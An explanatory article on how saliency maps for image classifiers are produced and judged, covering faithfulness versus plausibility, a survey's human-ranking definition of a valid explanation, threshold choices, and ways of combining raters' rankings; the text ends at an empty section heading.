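# Judging explanations of single neural network decisions by human rankings, and approximating those rankings with metrics

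## Saliency maps and the people who judge them

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a neural network's classification of it, usually as a heatmap over the image. Saliency maps belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Researchers have proposed many methods for making these maps, and two methods applied to the same image and network often give different results. One way to decide which map is better is to have people rank several maps of the same decision. This is slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic metrics, scores that a computer calculates without asking anyone, in the hope that they agree with the rankings people would give.

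### From pixels to an explanation

An image classifier is a function that takes in pixels and outputs one score per class. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes. Layers of simple units connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The network labels the image with the class that has the highest score.

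A network might label a photograph of a husky standing in snow as "husky". The label alone doesn't show whether the dog or the snow produced it. One saliency map of this decision might highlight the dog, and another the snow.

Both maps are instance-wise explanations, which explain one decision on one input, whereas a model explanation describes the whole network. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) define an instance-wise explanation as another representation of the input that contains no more numbers than the input. They also expect it to carry simple but essential information about the decision. A map with one value per pixel has 50,176 numbers, a third as many as the input, so the dog map and the snow map both meet the formal part of the definition. That part is very permissive, however, and random noise would also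 meet it.

### Five ways to make a map

The plain gradient is the oldest of the methods that recur in this literature. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) asked how much the class score would change if one pixel changed slightly. Near a given image, the score S is roughly linear, S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where I is the image and w holds the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel value. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all of w in a single backward pass. Each pixel's brightness in the map is the largest absolute derivative among its three colour values. The map shows bright specks on a dark background, usually denser around the object.

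Guided Backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), alters the backward pass. It blocks the signal at each unit that was inactive on the forward pass, and wherever the returning signal is negative, so that only influences that raise the score get through. The result at the pixels is no longer a true gradient. The map looks like a fine greyscale drawing of edges, and a viewer could make out the husky's eyes and the outline of its ears. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) compared the two kinds of map for one network and found the guided ones slightly sharper, with fewer high-scoring pixels.

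Grad-CAM works further inside the network. By the last convolutional layer the image has become a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each grid Aₖ a weight αₖ, the average over the grid of the derivative of the class score. They add up the weighted grids and set negative values to zero:

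L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

In the networks they used, L is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which they stretched to the size of the photograph. The viewer sees a soft blob, typically red and yellow over the important region and blue elsewhere. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a patch 16 pixels across, which is too coarse to pick out whiskers. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the averaging also dilutes the signal from a small target, such as a lesion in a medical scan, into the background.

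LIME does not need access to the inside of the network. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide the photograph into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and make many copies with random patches greyed out. They run the network on every copy and fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which patches are present, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The explanation shows the patches with the largest positive weights on a grey background. In 2016, computing one explanation for a large image network took around ten minutes.

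Occlusion is the simplest method to describe. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In their photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, hiding the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label. The resulting heatmap is coarse and smooth. It plots the remaining probability, so blue marks the important region, which can be the reverse of Grad-CAM's colours.

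These differences in looks complicate human ratings of maps, because a rater may respond to a map's appearance as well as its content. Selvaraju and colleagues took images that each contained two kinds of object, made a map for one of the two, and asked 43 online workers which object the map depicted. Workers answered correctly for 44.44% of the Guided Backpropagation maps and 53.33% of the maps from Deconvolution, an older, related method. Yet the researchers remarked that the Guided Backpropagation maps were more aesthetically pleasing, an impression they did not measure. Guided Backpropagation scored low because it draws nearly the same picture whichever class it is supposed to explain. When the researchers multiplied its maps by Grad-CAM's, accuracy rose to 61.23%.

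The same map can also appear in several visual styles, such as a continuous heatmap or contour lines. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) hypothesizes that style matters most when a map fits the object imperfectly, because a map that clearly hits or misses the object leaves little to interpret.

It is less certain how much a map's appearance affects ratings in practice. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) predicted before collecting data that people would prefer Guided Backpropagation, on the theory that human vision favours edges over surfaces. Among 166 participants, they found no significant difference in satisfaction or trust between Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and LIME. However, each participant saw only one method, and a crisp map may have more of an advantage when people rank maps side by side.

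### Why there is no answer key

The label "husky" is easy to check because a person has looked at the photograph and recorded what is in it. No comparable record exists for a saliency map. People can outline the dog, and many image collections include such outlines, but an outline only shows where the dog is. The evidence the network relied on is internal and, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues stress, need not coincide with the outlined region. If the network relied on the snow, judging maps by the outline would penalize a correct map and reward a poor one that happens to land on the dog.

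The network's owner can read every weight and replay every step of the calculation, but there is no agreed way to reduce millions of multiplications to one importance value per pixel. Each of the five methods does this differently. The right summary also depends on the question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) observes that the field has no consensus on what saliency maps are for, and distinguishes between "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". A single map cannot correctly answer all three, because a feature such as fur texture may settle the choice between two breeds but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat.

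Researchers have partial ways around the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple text classifiers on book and DVD reviews, each built to use at most ten features for any one decision, so that the important words were known in advance. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. But a classifier that people can read directly hardly needs an explanation method, and success on it is weak evidence that the method would work on a deep network.

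The same researchers also deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf, but no husky, had snow behind it. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, so it labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. The researchers therefore knew at least which region of the image the classifier relied on. Nobody knows this for an ordinary network trained on a million photographs. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) still gives the lack of ground-truth maps in most datasets as the reason evaluation is hard.

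Huang and colleagues propose using people's ranking of the possible explanations of a decision as the ground truth, and they call an explanation valid if people score it high enough. They concede that this ranking is hard to approximate, and researchers seldom collect it. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, included any kind of human study. A keyword search will have missed some, but hardly enough to change the conclusion that such studies are rare.

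Researchers use automatic metrics in large part because studies with people take time and money for each new method. Kares and colleagues add that individual biases affect the answers. A metric can score thousands of maps overnight, for example by blacking out the highest-ranked pixels in each map and recording how far the class score falls. Some researchers regard such metrics as a complement to human studies, while others hope to use them as a proxy that makes at least some of those studies unnecessary.

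### Faithful, plausible, useful

"Good" can mean several things when people or metrics judge a map. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which discusses language models, distinguishes two properties that authors often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the network's decision, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the network's output was correct.

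With the husky there are four cases, if one assumes that people expect a network to recognise a dog by the dog:

| | The network relied on the dog | The network relied on the snow |
|---|---|---|
| **The map highlights the dog** | faithful and plausible | plausible but unfaithful |
| **The map highlights the snow** | neither | faithful but implausible |

A rater can see whether a map is persuasive (its row in the table) but not whether it is faithful to the network (its column). Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, since anyone who understood the network well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They worry most about the top right-hand case, where an explanation is persuasive but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not match how the model reached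 its output.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, because an explanation is smaller than the network and has to leave something out. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a completely faithful explanation would arguably be the full description of the model, which nobody could understand. Tests of faithfulness are indirect. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

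A third property is usefulness, which is how much an explanation helps people do things such as predict the network's next output or spot a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with their rigged wolf classifier on 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The students first saw ten predictions without explanations, including the husky in snow classified as "wolf". Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the LIME maps for the same photographs, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some of that change may come from having a second look, but it was large, and it came from maps that most people would find implausible as pictures of a wolf.

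In that experiment the maps helped because they were faithful, but an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. For the husky images, the equivalent is a method that colours the dog when the label is correct and a random patch of background when it is not. Conversely, a speckled gradient map may accurately record the network's sensitivity to each pixel, and the viewer may still learn nothing from it.

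### Putting a number on agreement

To find out whether a metric can stand in for people, researchers score the same items both ways and calculate a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how close the two sets of scores come to a straight-line relation. For scores x and y with means x̄ and ȳ it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Spearman correlation is the usual rank correlation. It throws away the size of the scores, replaces them with ranks, and calculates Pearson correlation on those. When no two items tie, this simplifies to

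ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose people rate four maps of the husky photograph from 1 to 5, and a metric scores them too (the numbers are invented):

| Map | People's mean rating | Rank | Metric score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| LIME | 4.0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3.0 | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
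| Plain gradient | 2.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Pearson correlation on the same scores is 0.68. If the metric had given LIME 9 instead of 0.9, the order and ρ would stay the same, but Pearson correlation would drop to 0.39. Spearman is usually the safer choice for rankings by people, because the distance between "good" and "very good" has no fixed size.

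The meaning of a rank correlation depends on which items are ranked. In the husky table the items are whole maps, but when researchers use rank correlation to compare two maps of one image, the items are locations in that image. Selvaraju and colleagues did this to argue that Grad-CAM is faithful, with occlusion maps as the reference. Averaged over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Grad-CAM scored higher, but both figures are low, and the reference is itself only one of the competing methods. In a separate test on a network that answers questions about images, they compared Grad-CAM with maps of where people had looked to answer the same questions. The correlation over 1,374 question-image pairs was 0.136, where random maps would give zero.

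## What makes an explanation valid under a human ranking

In their survey (2018, revised 2020), Huang and colleagues use the idea of a human ranking to formally define when an explanation is valid. Applying this definition to real saliency maps requires several choices that the survey leaves open, and these choices can change which maps are valid.

### The definition

Huang and colleagues write the network as a function f and its input x as a list of s₁ numbers. An explanation of the decision on x, written expl(f, x), has t numbers, where t ≤ s₁.

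The human ranking is a function, eval_H. It takes an input x and an explanation e from the set E of possible explanations, and returns a value from 0 to 1. A higher value means a better explanation. The explanation is valid if

eval_H(x, expl(f, x)) > 1 − ε

where ε is a positive number. With ε = 0.2, a map of the husky photograph needs a value above 0.8. Huang and colleagues have in mind an algorithm that highlights part of an image, and they expect that users could rank all the highlighted images.

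Two practical problems arise before the threshold matters. Every explanation in E has the same length t, but a Grad-CAM map has 14 × 14 = 196 numbers before stretching and a plain gradient map has 50,176, so researchers first have to resize them to a common length. Raters also see only a presentation of the numbers. The survey divides explaining into extraction, which produces the numbers, and exhibition, which presents them to the user, and it concentrates on extraction. If a researcher draws the same 196 numbers in two visual styles, the formula gives both pictures the same value, but raters may well score them differently.

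### Why the ranking is hard to approximate

Huang and colleagues concede that the ranking is hard to approximate, and compare it with the use of distance metrics to measure human perception. Researchers who study whether tiny changes to an image can fool a network need to know whether a person would notice the changes. They can't ask someone about every altered image, so they calculate a distance between the pixel values of the original and altered images and assume that images a small distance apart look the same.

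The usual distances are simple. L₀ counts how many values changed, L₁ adds up the sizes of the changes, L₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and L∞ is the largest single change. Suppose the husky photograph has pixel values from 0 to 1. One altered copy is brighter by 0.02 everywhere, and another has a small black area, 10 by 10 pixels, painted white:

| Distance from the original | Slightly brighter copy | Copy with a white square |
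|---|---|---|
| L₀ | 150,528 | 300 |
| L₁ | 3,011 | 300 |
| L₂ | 7.8 | 17.3 |
| L∞ | 0.02 | 1 |

The copy with the square is closer to the original under L₀ and L₁, while the brighter copy is closer under L₂ and L∞. Most people would probably notice the square and miss the brightening, so L₂ and L∞ match human perception better here, but that doesn't make them good measures of it in general. The survey mentions alternatives such as SSIM, which compares the structure of two images, and notes that they are harder to compute with.

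Explanations are arguably a harder case than image similarity. A distance between images has to obey some rules, such as being the same in both directions, while eval_H only has to lie between 0 and 1 and give better explanations higher values. People can also say fairly easily whether two photographs look the same, but "better explanation" can mean several things to them.

### Three readings of the threshold

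The survey calls the output of eval_H a probability value and, a few lines later, a ranking. A ranking only puts maps in order, so it contains no number to compare with 0.8. There are at least three sensible ways to get such a number.

eval_H could be the mean of raters' scores for a map, each from 0 to 1. It could also be the share of other candidates that the map ranks above, which fits the survey's description of a valid explanation as one that people rank sufficiently high. Or it could be the share of raters who find the map acceptable. This reading fits the word "probability" best, because that share estimates the chance that a randomly chosen rater would accept the map.

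Suppose ten raters judge five maps of the husky photograph, with ε = 0.2. The numbers are invented, and values above the threshold of 0.8 are in bold:

| Map | Mean score | Share of other maps beaten | Share of raters who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.82** | **1.00** | 0.70 |
| B | **0.81** | 0.75 | **0.90** |
| C | 0.77 | 0.50 | **0.90** |
| D | 0.55 | 0.25 | under 0.50 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.00 | under 0.50 |

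No map is valid under all three definitions. Maps A and B are valid by mean score, only A by share of maps beaten, and B and C by acceptance.

The differences are not caused by rounding. Suppose a rater accepts any map they score at least 0.6. Map A could get its mean of 0.82 from seven raters who gave it 1.0 and three who gave it 0.4, so most raters love it but three reject it. Map C could get its 0.77 from nine raters who gave it 0.8 and one who gave it 0.5, so nobody is enthusiastic about it but all except one accept it. Which map is the better explanation depends on what one wants from a valid explanation, and the survey doesn't settle that.

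Mean scores depend on how raters use the scale. Replacing every mean in the table with its square root keeps the order the same but raises C to 0.88, which makes it valid too. Raters' habits can have a similar effect, because a threshold of 0.8 is easy to pass if most scores are close to 1. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), which concerns explanations of single neurons rather than of decisions, reports that when raters effectively had only the two ends of a scale to choose from, they tended to favour the positive end.

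Acceptance avoids some of this but needs a second threshold, the point at which a rater finds a map acceptable. It is also coarse when there are few raters. Because the inequality is strict, eight acceptances out of ten are not enough at ε = 0.2, and with five raters, all five must accept the map. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), which studies written explanations, reports results under a standard that requires all three annotators to find an explanation acceptable. With three raters, any ε up to one third sets the same requirement.

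If "valid" is meant to judge a single map, acceptance is probably the most natural reading. The share of maps beaten depends heavily on which other maps are in the comparison, so it is better suited to choosing the best of them.

### The candidate set

Suppose the researchers add three maps to the five above, and raters rank all three below E. Map B now beats six of the seven other maps, a share of 0.86, and becomes valid by share of maps beaten, even though B, the raters' opinion of it and the network have not changed. Adding only one map would not have been enough, because B would then beat four of the five others, which is exactly 0.8, and the share must be above 0.8.

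In general, if there are n maps and no ties, the map in place k beats (n − k)/(n − 1) of the others. It is valid if

k − 1 < ε(n − 1)

At ε = 0.2, this makes one map valid when there are two to six candidates, two when there are seven to eleven, and twenty when there are 101. The threshold therefore works as a quota. The top map is always valid, even if all the candidates are bad, and a good map can fail if enough others rank above it.

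The quota is especially crude when there are few candidates. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 12 participants ranked sets of three written explanations covering 40 factual claims. With three candidates, the middle one beats half of the others, so it can only be valid if ε is above 0.5.

A tie can also leave no map valid. If one of the ten raters raises their score for B by 0.1, B's mean rises from 0.81 to 0.82 and equals A's. A and B no longer beat each other, and each beats only three of the four other maps, so neither is valid.

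The survey's candidate set, E, contains all possible explanations. Taken literally, this includes every possible grid of numbers, nearly all of which look like noise. Almost any map with a recognisable shape would rank above nearly all of E and so be valid. A real study compares a handful of maps that the researchers chose, so anyone promoting a new method has a reason to choose weak maps to compare it with. Including the same few reference maps in every study, such as random noise and a plain outline of the object, would make results easier to compare.

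The candidate set may affect mean scores and acceptance even though their formulas don't include it, because a mediocre map can look good beside a bad one. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* considered having participants rank competing explanations of the same neuron, which would have shown directly which one people preferred. It instead had participants judge each explanation without seeing the others, which removes side-by-side contrast but also gives up the direct comparison.

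### Who judges, and for what purpose

The survey says only that "human users" do the ranking. Its introduction mentions users as different as a person affected by an automated loan decision and an investigator writing a formal report on a system's unexpected behaviour. There is little reason to expect these two to rank explanations the same way.

Raters' expertise can strongly affect which explanation they prefer. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives the example of a questionnaire about recognising a bullmastiff, a breed of guard dog. People who know little about dogs may prefer a map that highlights general dog features to one that highlights what distinguishes a bullmastiff. Dog breeders and members of the public could therefore disagree about which of the two maps is valid.

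Raters' purposes also differ. According to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts* (2025), an explanation is good for a data scientist to the extent that it shows the actual decision criteria, so that bad ones become visible, and good for an end user to the extent that it helps them check the decision. In the husky example, a data scientist looking for faults would want to see the snow if the network relied on it. An end user confirming that the animal is a husky would get more from a map of its face.

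*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) goes further and values an explanation only by how much it improves someone's expected performance on a decision. On that view, it makes little sense to ask which map is better before naming the decision.

The participants ranked explanations of factual claims on five criteria: helpfulness for fact-checking, coverage of the relevant information, lack of redundancy, consistency with the input, and overall quality. A longer explanation could rank first on coverage and last on lack of redundancy. It would then have at least two values of eval_H, but the definition allows only one. The simplest fix is to index eval_H by the group of raters and the question they answered.

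### Choosing ε

ε has no standard value. Huang and colleagues require only that it be positive, and they don't give a number or a way to find one. If ε is greater than 1, the threshold is negative and every explanation is valid, including random noise. Calling a map "valid" is therefore very uninformative unless ε is stated.

In the worked example, the number of maps that are valid by mean score depends on ε, with none at 0.15, two at 0.2, and three at 0.25. Under the other two readings, the verdicts are the same at all three values. Researchers can easily run and report this kind of check. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports one for a different threshold, also called ε, which sets how large a drop in a metric's score must be to count in a test of that metric. As that threshold varied from 0.0001 to 0.01, mostly the same metrics passed.

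Related work on the stability of explanations gives numerical thresholds, but they are specific to each study. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a map stays the same when someone slightly alters the image. It cites a rule of thumb that two maps are consistent if their Pearson correlation is above 0.6 and inconsistent if it is below 0.4, and adds that such thresholds may vary with how strict users want to be. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) scores how closely explanations of one input agree across models that make equivalent predictions. It recommends reporting an explanation if the score is above 0.7 and not treating any single explanation as definitive if the score is below 0.5, a value chosen to match a cut-off used elsewhere in its experiments. Neither paper measures human approval, so their thresholds give no basis for choosing one for eval_H.

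Both leave the verdict open in a middle zone, and the definition of validity could use one too. By acceptance, map A fails with 0.70, just as map E does with far less. Jacovi and Goldberg object to all-or-nothing verdicts on faithfulness and call for a graded notion, because a binary one may set an unrealistic bar. Their objection seems fair here too, and the value of eval_H could be published along with the verdict without losing anything.

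No standard has emerged, perhaps for good reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), which is about language models' accounts of decisions, deliberately proposes no universal numerical threshold because different sciences understand explanation differently. It recommends standardising what researchers must report instead. For human rankings, an equivalent report would state who the raters were, what their task was, what the candidates were, how the threshold was interpreted and the value of ε.

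### From one map to a method

The definition applies to one explanation of one input. Researchers usually want to know whether a method such as Grad-CAM is good, which the survey doesn't define. One could require the method's maps to be valid on all inputs or a stated share of them, or average eval_H over the inputs and compare the average with the threshold.

Suppose two methods each explain ten photographs, again with ε = 0.2. Method P scores 0.95 on eight photographs and 0.30 on the other two. Method Q scores 0.79 on every one. P's average is 0.82 and its maps are valid on 80% of the photographs, so it passes a test based on the average and also one that requires, for example, valid maps on 75% of the photographs. Q fails both tests, with an average of 0.79 and no valid maps. But if ε rises to 0.25, Q is valid on every photograph, while P still fails on two. Q might be the safer choice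 for a doctor who has to rely on each single map.

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* already measures written explanations this way. A system picks one of five candidate explanations for each input, and the paper reports the percentage of inputs for which the system picked an acceptable one.

Huang and colleagues' *SAFARI* measures the worst case and the share of failures separately. It searches the slightly altered copies of an image for the one whose map differs most from the original map while the network still classifies it correctly, and it estimates the proportion of copies whose maps differ too much. It does the same for the opposite failure, in which the label changes but the map stays nearly the same. Because such failures are normally rare, random sampling tends to miss them, so the researchers needed special search and estimation techniques.

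Human studies can't use those techniques on a large scale, because every extra map takes up a rater's time. If raters judge maps for 100 randomly chosen photographs and find every map valid, the researchers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. No realistic study can therefore show that a method is valid on all inputs. It is more sensible to aim to show that the method is valid on a stated share of inputs, as long as the researchers also say which population of images they sampled.

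LIME can produce different explanations of the same prediction because it works from random samples, as Huang points out in the slides for a talk, *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*. For LIME, expl(f, x) is therefore not a single map, and the map may be valid in some runs but not others. A study of LIME would need several runs per image, even before generalising to other images.

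### The missing network

The function f appears in the definition of validity only as an input to the explanation method. The human ranking, eval_H(x, e), depends only on the image and the map. Two networks might both label the photograph "husky", one because of the dog and the other because of the snow. If a method produces the same dog map for both, eval_H is the same for both, so either both explanations are valid or neither is, even though the map is right about only one network.

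The formula omits even the network's label, f(x), so a map of why the network said "husky" gets the same value as an identical map of why it said "wolf". Researchers can easily fix this by showing raters the label and writing eval_H(x, f(x), e). Including f itself is much harder, since no rater can take in a function with millions of weights.

Definitions that don't involve people avoid this difficulty. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines an evaluation criterion as a function μ(f, g; x) of the network f, the explanation method g and the input x. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a broad class of such criteria, which compare the input with altered versions of it, assess the explanation against the network's response to each comparison, and combine the assessments into a result.

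Huang and colleagues' survey itself contains a second kind of "valid explanation" that does depend on the network. An anchor is a rule A about the input, such as "the bottom of the picture is light". The rule is valid for an input x if it holds for x and

P(f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z) > 1 − ε

where z is another input drawn at random from those that satisfy the rule. In other words, the network almost always gives the same label when the rule holds. The right-hand side is the same as in the definition based on human ranking, but here ε has a clear meaning: it is the share of cases in which the rule may fail. One can choose it the way one chooses a tolerable error rate.

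The deliberately flawed wolf classifier from the previous section shows how much the two kinds of validity can differ. On its test photographs, "there is snow or a light background at the bottom" would be a valid anchor for any ε, because the classifier labeled every such photograph "wolf". People asked to rank explanations of why an animal is a wolf would probably rank this one near last.

### Later definitions by the same researchers

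*Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2019), which shares three authors with the survey, defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is sufficient for the network to give the same label when all other pixels take the background colour. This definition is closer to the anchor than to the human ranking. Running the network is enough to check sufficiency, so no one has to rank the explanations.

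Finding a minimal set is computationally intractable, so their tool approximates it. It makes 2,000 copies of the image with random pixels masked and records which copies keep the original label. It ranks each pixel by how its visibility relates to keeping or losing the label. Finally, it adds pixels to an empty image in that order until the network returns the original label. The resulting set may contain some unnecessary pixels. Sun and colleagues argue that this might not be a disadvantage, since earlier research found that people prefer explanations with some redundancy. If so, the ideal explanation by their definition is not the one people would rank highest.

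Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), including Kroening and Sun from the survey, develop the approach further in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. Their explanations cover 3% to 5% of an image on average, and less than 1% of one photograph of a ladybird. They hold that a good explanation should reveal the information a model uses, even if humans don't find it intuitive. In the husky example, a small patch of snow would be a good explanation if it were enough to produce the label.

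This definition also leaves open what should replace the hidden pixels. Sun and colleagues use the background colour, while Chockler and colleagues take values from a predefined dataset. A set of pixels might be sufficient with one replacement and not with the other. But anyone with access to the network can repeat the check and get the same answer, which is an advantage over a definition that depends on who the raters were.

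These researchers' later work makes little use of the human-ranking definition. The publisher's outline of *Machine Learning Safety*, the 2023 textbook by Huang, Jin and Ruan, divides the book into safety properties, threats, solutions and extended solutions. A library catalogue's chapter list includes robustness verification but nothing on explanation. Huang's slides, which cite the book, still describe trustworthiness as certification plus explanation. They define an explanation by sufficiency and minimality, add that it should not be obvious, and include no human ranking or validity threshold.

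The slides still leave some role for human judgement. According to the slides, certification requires correct explanations as well as correct classifications, and four images with their explanations illustrate this. Red labels mark the misclassified images and those with "counter-intuitive explanations", and a person has to decide which explanations are counter-intuitive.

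## How people's rankings are collected and combined

To get a value of eval_H for a real map, researchers must choose photographs and candidate maps, recruit raters, ask them a question, and combine the answers into one number per map. Each step can change the result. The form of the answers also largely determines how the validity threshold can be interpreted. Scores on a scale give a mean, orderings give the share of other maps ranked below a given map, and yes-or-no verdicts give the share of raters who accept the map.

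### Scores, orderings and pairs

Raters can give each map a score, usually from 1 to 5. They can instead arrange all the maps of one decision from best to worst, or look at two maps at a time and pick the better one. The formats differ in the work they require and in what they leave out:

| Format | Work for 5 maps | Work for 21 maps | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5 scores | 21 scores | Which of two maps with the same score the rater prefers |
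| Full ordering | 7 comparisons | 66 comparisons | How far apart the maps are, and whether any of them is good |
| Pairwise choices | 10 choices | 210 choices | Whether either map in a pair is good |

The figures for a full ordering are what a perfectly efficient rater would need in the worst case, and few people could sort 21 heatmaps that efficiently. Pairwise comparison of n maps requires n(n − 1)/2 choices, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of maps.

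Scores take little effort to collect, and only they let a rater report that every map is bad. But raters use scales differently. A strict rater's 3 may mean the same as a generous rater's 4, and if the two score different maps, the generous rater's maps rank higher even if they are no better. Orderings and pairwise choices avoid this problem.

Scores also depend on what else the rater has seen. In early tests for *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, participants judged one picture at a time. Their answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order of the pictures, so the researchers switched to showing nine versions of a map together in a grid.

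Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, instead asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare explanation methods for images, text, audio and sensor data. The workers preferred explanation by example, which shows similar cases from the training data, in every domain except the sentiment of texts, where they preferred LIME's marking of words. For images, this means they preferred examples to saliency maps, which a study comparing only saliency maps could not have shown.

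### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to turn pairwise choices into one score per map. It gives each map a score s and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Suppose raters prefer A to B in 15 of 20 comparisons. The odds are 15 to 5, or 3 to 1, and the estimated difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln 3, or about 1.1. If they also prefer B to C in 12 of 20 comparisons, the estimated difference between B and C is ln 1.5, or about 0.4. The model then predicts that A would beat C with odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Researchers can therefore skip many of the 210 pairs, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the maps. If raters have also compared A and C directly, researchers look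 for the scores that make all the observed choices most likely.

Twenty comparisons give only a rough estimate of the difference between A and B. If they are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 2.1, so the true rate at which raters prefer A could be anywhere from 52% to 89%. If A had won all 20, there would be no finite best estimate, because a larger difference would always fit the data better.

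### Anchors

The Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves its predictions unchanged, so a score on its own can't be compared with 1 − ε or show whether the maps are all excellent or all useless. Full orderings have the same problem.

One solution is an anchor, a fixed candidate whose score the researchers set to zero. Suppose the anchor is a random map and raters prefer B to it in 14 of 20 comparisons, odds of 7 to 3. Since A's odds are three times B's, the model predicts that A beats the random map with odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5% of the time. The chance of beating the anchor lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as eval_H. With ε = 0.2, a map is valid if its chance of beating the anchor is above 80%, which means a score above ln 4, or about 1.39. A's score is 1.95 and B's is 0.85, so only A is valid.

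Changing the anchor can change whether a map counts as valid. If the anchor were a plain outline of the dog and B beat it in only 10 of 20 comparisons, A's chance of beating it would be 75%, and neither map would be valid. Random noise is easy to beat, but an outline probably isn't if raters expect a map to cover the object.

Researchers could also use no explanation as the anchor, by showing the photograph and label without a map. A map would then score zero if raters were just as happy without it, and below zero if they considered it worse than no map. These scores would be easier to interpret than scores measured against noise.

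### Majorities that go in a circle

Bradley-Terry places all the maps on a single line, but the preferences of a group don't always fit on one. Suppose three raters order three maps like this:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer map A to map B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but their combined preferences form a cycle in which each map loses to another by 2 to 1, so no group ranking agrees with all three majorities.

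Bradley-Terry gives the three maps equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair, although every pair split 2 to 1. Someone who saw only the scores would think the raters had no preference.

Averaging scores from 1 to 5 can hide a circle in the raters' preferences, where two of three raters prefer map A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each rater gives 5 to their first choice, 3 to their second and 1 to their third, all three maps have a mean of 3. If rater 1 then gives B a 4 instead of a 3, B wins with a mean of 3.33, even though two of the three raters still prefer A to B. The winner depends on how one person uses the scale. No formula for combining the answers removes the conflict, but researchers can at least publish the counts for each pair so that readers can see it.

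### Measuring how far raters agree

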